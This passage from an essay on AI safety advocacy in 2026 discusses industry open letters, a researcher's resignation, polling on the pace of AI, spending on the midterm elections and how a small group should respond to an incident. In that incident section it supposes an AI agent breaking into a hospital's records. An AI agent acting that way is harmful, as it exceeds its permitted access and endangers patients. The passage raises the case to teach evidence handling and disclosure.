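| What followed | No noticeable pause; Musk announced his own AI company within four months | No ban; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar later announced a bill for one | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in August; Amodei called for limits on pace in September |

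The pause letter did not lead to a pause, but it may have changed the debate. Surveys by Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter came out between those two surveys, but so did GPT-4, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. These figures can't show how much, if at all, the letter contributed to the increase.

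The superintelligence statement probably helped popularise the demand for a ban, since Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same central idea. But no company or government has adopted the ban.

The Hugging Face breach better explains much of what happened after Pacing the Frontier than the letter itself does, although the letter seems the most successful of the three judged only by what followed. OpenAI disclosed the breach a week before the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training. The companies would probably have paused some work that summer without any letter.

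The signers also asked very little of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted help with the tools for a possible slowdown, not a slowdown itself. Both companies could therefore endorse the letter without delaying any models. OpenAI's statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

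The letter probably helped most by showing each company's staff and leaders that their rivals were worried too. A company that expects to slow down alone has a strong reason not to try. To support the claim that the letter had a larger effect, one would need to identify a decision that was not already under way, or an official who has said that the letter mattered.

### Staff pressure and Jacob Coxon's resignation

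Employees have more influence than most campaigners because AI companies find them hard to replace. They can use that influence to defeat oversight as well as strengthen it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

Pressure from workers can change a company's decisions, but the effect may not last. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. About two months after the letter became public, Google said it would not renew its contract for the project. In 2025, however, it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

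When employees at several companies act together, it is harder for an employer to argue that a competitor will take the work. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers said officials were using each company's fear that the others would give in, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They meant the letter to remove that fear by showing where everyone stood.

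A resignation can draw attention even faster. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the posts at length. In them, he said that preventing a global race might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

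Coxon was believable partly because he gave up Anthropic shares by leaving. He quit two months before they would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

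But Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. His resignation offered an informed person's judgement of where the industry was heading, but no evidence of a hidden incident, such as a leaked log or test result.

Politicians responded within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind the same legislation. This overstates Coxon's influence. Coxon probably made an existing effort more urgent, since members of Congress had introduced both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act in July.

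Coxon's clearest effect was in New York, where he testified to the City Council at the Speaker's request on 5 October, 27 days after his posts. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the Speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. The bills under discussion would let some people harmed by AI sue developers and would give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Coxon told the council that a kill switch might help in the short term but that frontier development needed to slow down.

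Leaving also has a drawback, because the company loses someone who was willing to object and could see its internal records. Anyone considering leaving should get legal advice first, especially about any agreement that limits what former employees may say. In 2024 OpenAI released former staff from such agreements within days of a press report that they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also testified in New York, had refused to sign one.

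### What the polls asked

Campaigners often quote polls showing that Americans want AI to slow down. Most polls do find this, but the exact figures depend on the question. The table compares four polls. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the oldest, and Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* gives its dates. The other three are from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which describes an AP-NORC poll.

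| Poll and sponsor | When and who | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 25 April–5 May 2025; nationally representative sample of US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63%, 2% and 19%; 16% not sure |
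| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels | A ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64%, 8% and 27% |

The claim that four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if AI development slows comes from the Gallup poll, which predates the Hugging Face breach by more than a year. Gallup did not ask which rules people meant, so someone who cared only about leaked medical records could have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

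Wiblin also repeats the popular claim that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Pew's February survey also found 2% for "too slowly", but 63% for "too quickly". The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 67% in the same survey didn't trust the government to regulate AI. The 67% in Wiblin's claim may come from mixing up the two questions, from turning "roughly two-thirds" into an exact number, or from a later poll.

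Two older claims, that 72% or 82% of Americans want to slow AI down and only 8% want to speed it up, come from the AI Policy Institute. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported the 72% figure, and TIME reported the 82% figure. The institute argues for regulation in its reports, so its questions deserve scrutiny. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which used a more neutral question, 49% said AI development was too fast.

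Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the institute's newer survey, it fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was safety standards instead of no regulation. In the same survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch", but respondents only had to agree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that mention no drawbacks. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of China leading in AI, though half still preferred limits.

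Campaigners can fairly say that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under rules, but not that most want it stopped. Very few wanted it stopped in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults.

The events of 2026 also don't seem to have changed public opinion much. The share of people saying AI is moving too fast was 63% in February and 64% in late September, after the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in May from yet another pollster. Differences in the polls' wording could hide a small change, but the breach and the resignation probably affected politicians more than the public, which was already worried.

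### AI and money in the November 2026 elections

Two large political groups fought over AI policy in the US midterms. Public First supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Leading the Future wants lighter federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, though two races were still undecided.

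The second group's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Results were mixed in the contests where money mattered more. In a June primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, industry groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

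Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. The fight over Bores also cost the group a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected.

The number of votes AI changed is harder to estimate. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters in earlier polls did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or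 fifth most important cause of the backlash.

Data centres may explain much of the difference. Democrats in Texas and Ohio used local anger about data centres to beat Republican incumbents, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and 43 cities voted to restrict the centres. But someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may not support testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. Campaigners for frontier safety rules will have to ask new members of Congress about those rules separately.

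### The first week after an incident

Suppose a digital rights group with six staff gets a call from a hospital technician, who says an AI agent has broken into the hospital's records and that the developer is keeping quiet. The group could work in this order:

1. **On day 1, preserve the evidence.** Ask the hospital to disconnect the affected machines from the network without wiping them, and to copy its logs before they expire. Save web pages and messages with the date and time. Calculate a hash for each file, a short code that would change if anyone edited it. Don't log in to anybody else's system to check the story, since this may be a crime.
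2. **On days 1 and 2, protect the source.** Move the conversation off work phones and accounts, and keep the technician's name apart from the files. Find a lawyer before anyone sends documents, because legal protection can depend on who receives them. Never show an original to the company. In 2017 a news site gave US officials a copy of a leaked document to check, and creases in it helped them identify the source, Reality Winner.
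3. **On days 2 to 4, establish the facts.** Keep separate lists of what somebody saw, what the logs show and what people only suspect. Ask an independent security specialist to look for other explanations, such as a human intruder. Put precise questions to the developer and give it a deadline, but don't delay a warning if other hospitals are exposed.
4. **By day 4, decide what to leave out.** Give the full method of attack to the developer, the software's maker and the national cyber agency or AI testing institute. Tell the public which kind of system is at risk and how to protect it. For anything biological, leave out the prompts and the model's answers altogether.
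5. **On day 5, choose one demand and the body that can meet it.** A developer can stop its agents today. A cyber agency can warn other hospitals, an attorney general can seek records in court, and a legislative committee can call witnesses. "Regulate AI" is a poor demand for this week because nobody who receives it can do it.
6. **On days 6 and 7, publish and follow up.** State how sure the group is of each claim and correct mistakes openly. Name the official who should answer and a date for the reply, then report whether it came.

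A small group should hand over work that it can't do well. If nobody on its staff can read server logs, a university laboratory or a security firm may analyze them for free, and their analysis will be more convincing than the group's own if the developer disputes the findings.

### Objections to public campaigns

Critics say campaigns exaggerate. Coxon told the New York hearing that on the current path humanity would "more likely than not" lose control to AI. He may sincerely believe this, but most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey thought such a catastrophe much less likely. Campaigners should present a forecast like his as one person's opinion, separately from documented events.

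Campaigners also don't need to defend the highest estimate of catastrophic risk. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the City Council's Speaker asked executives to estimate the risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, but that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance would be equally unacceptable. If a company concedes that, campaigners can focus on whether the safeguards work.

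Good evidence supports the objection that funders steer campaigns. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. A developer could benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't. Leading the Future, on the other side, has the same problem because its donors profit from light regulation. This is a reason to read both groups' proposals closely, not to prefer either.

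Publishing donors' names helps, but it doesn't show whether the money affects what a group asks for. Checking whether the group ever opposes its funder reveals more. For example, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, so a group that takes Anthropic's money but defends those laws has shown some independence. Small organisations can also limit how much of their income comes from any one AI company.

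Public anger could speed up legislation but also make it worse. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident many people will want to punish AI companies, legislators who know little about AI will take over, and campaigners will unite around the slogan "ban superintelligence". He thinks people should draft good bills now, while there is still time to think carefully.

Public anger can help pass a law, but someone still has to write its definitions. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that worried voters are less extreme than calls for a ban imply, since two-thirds preferred safety standards when offered a choice between the two. A group that publishes a workable bill before the next incident gives frightened legislators something better to vote for.
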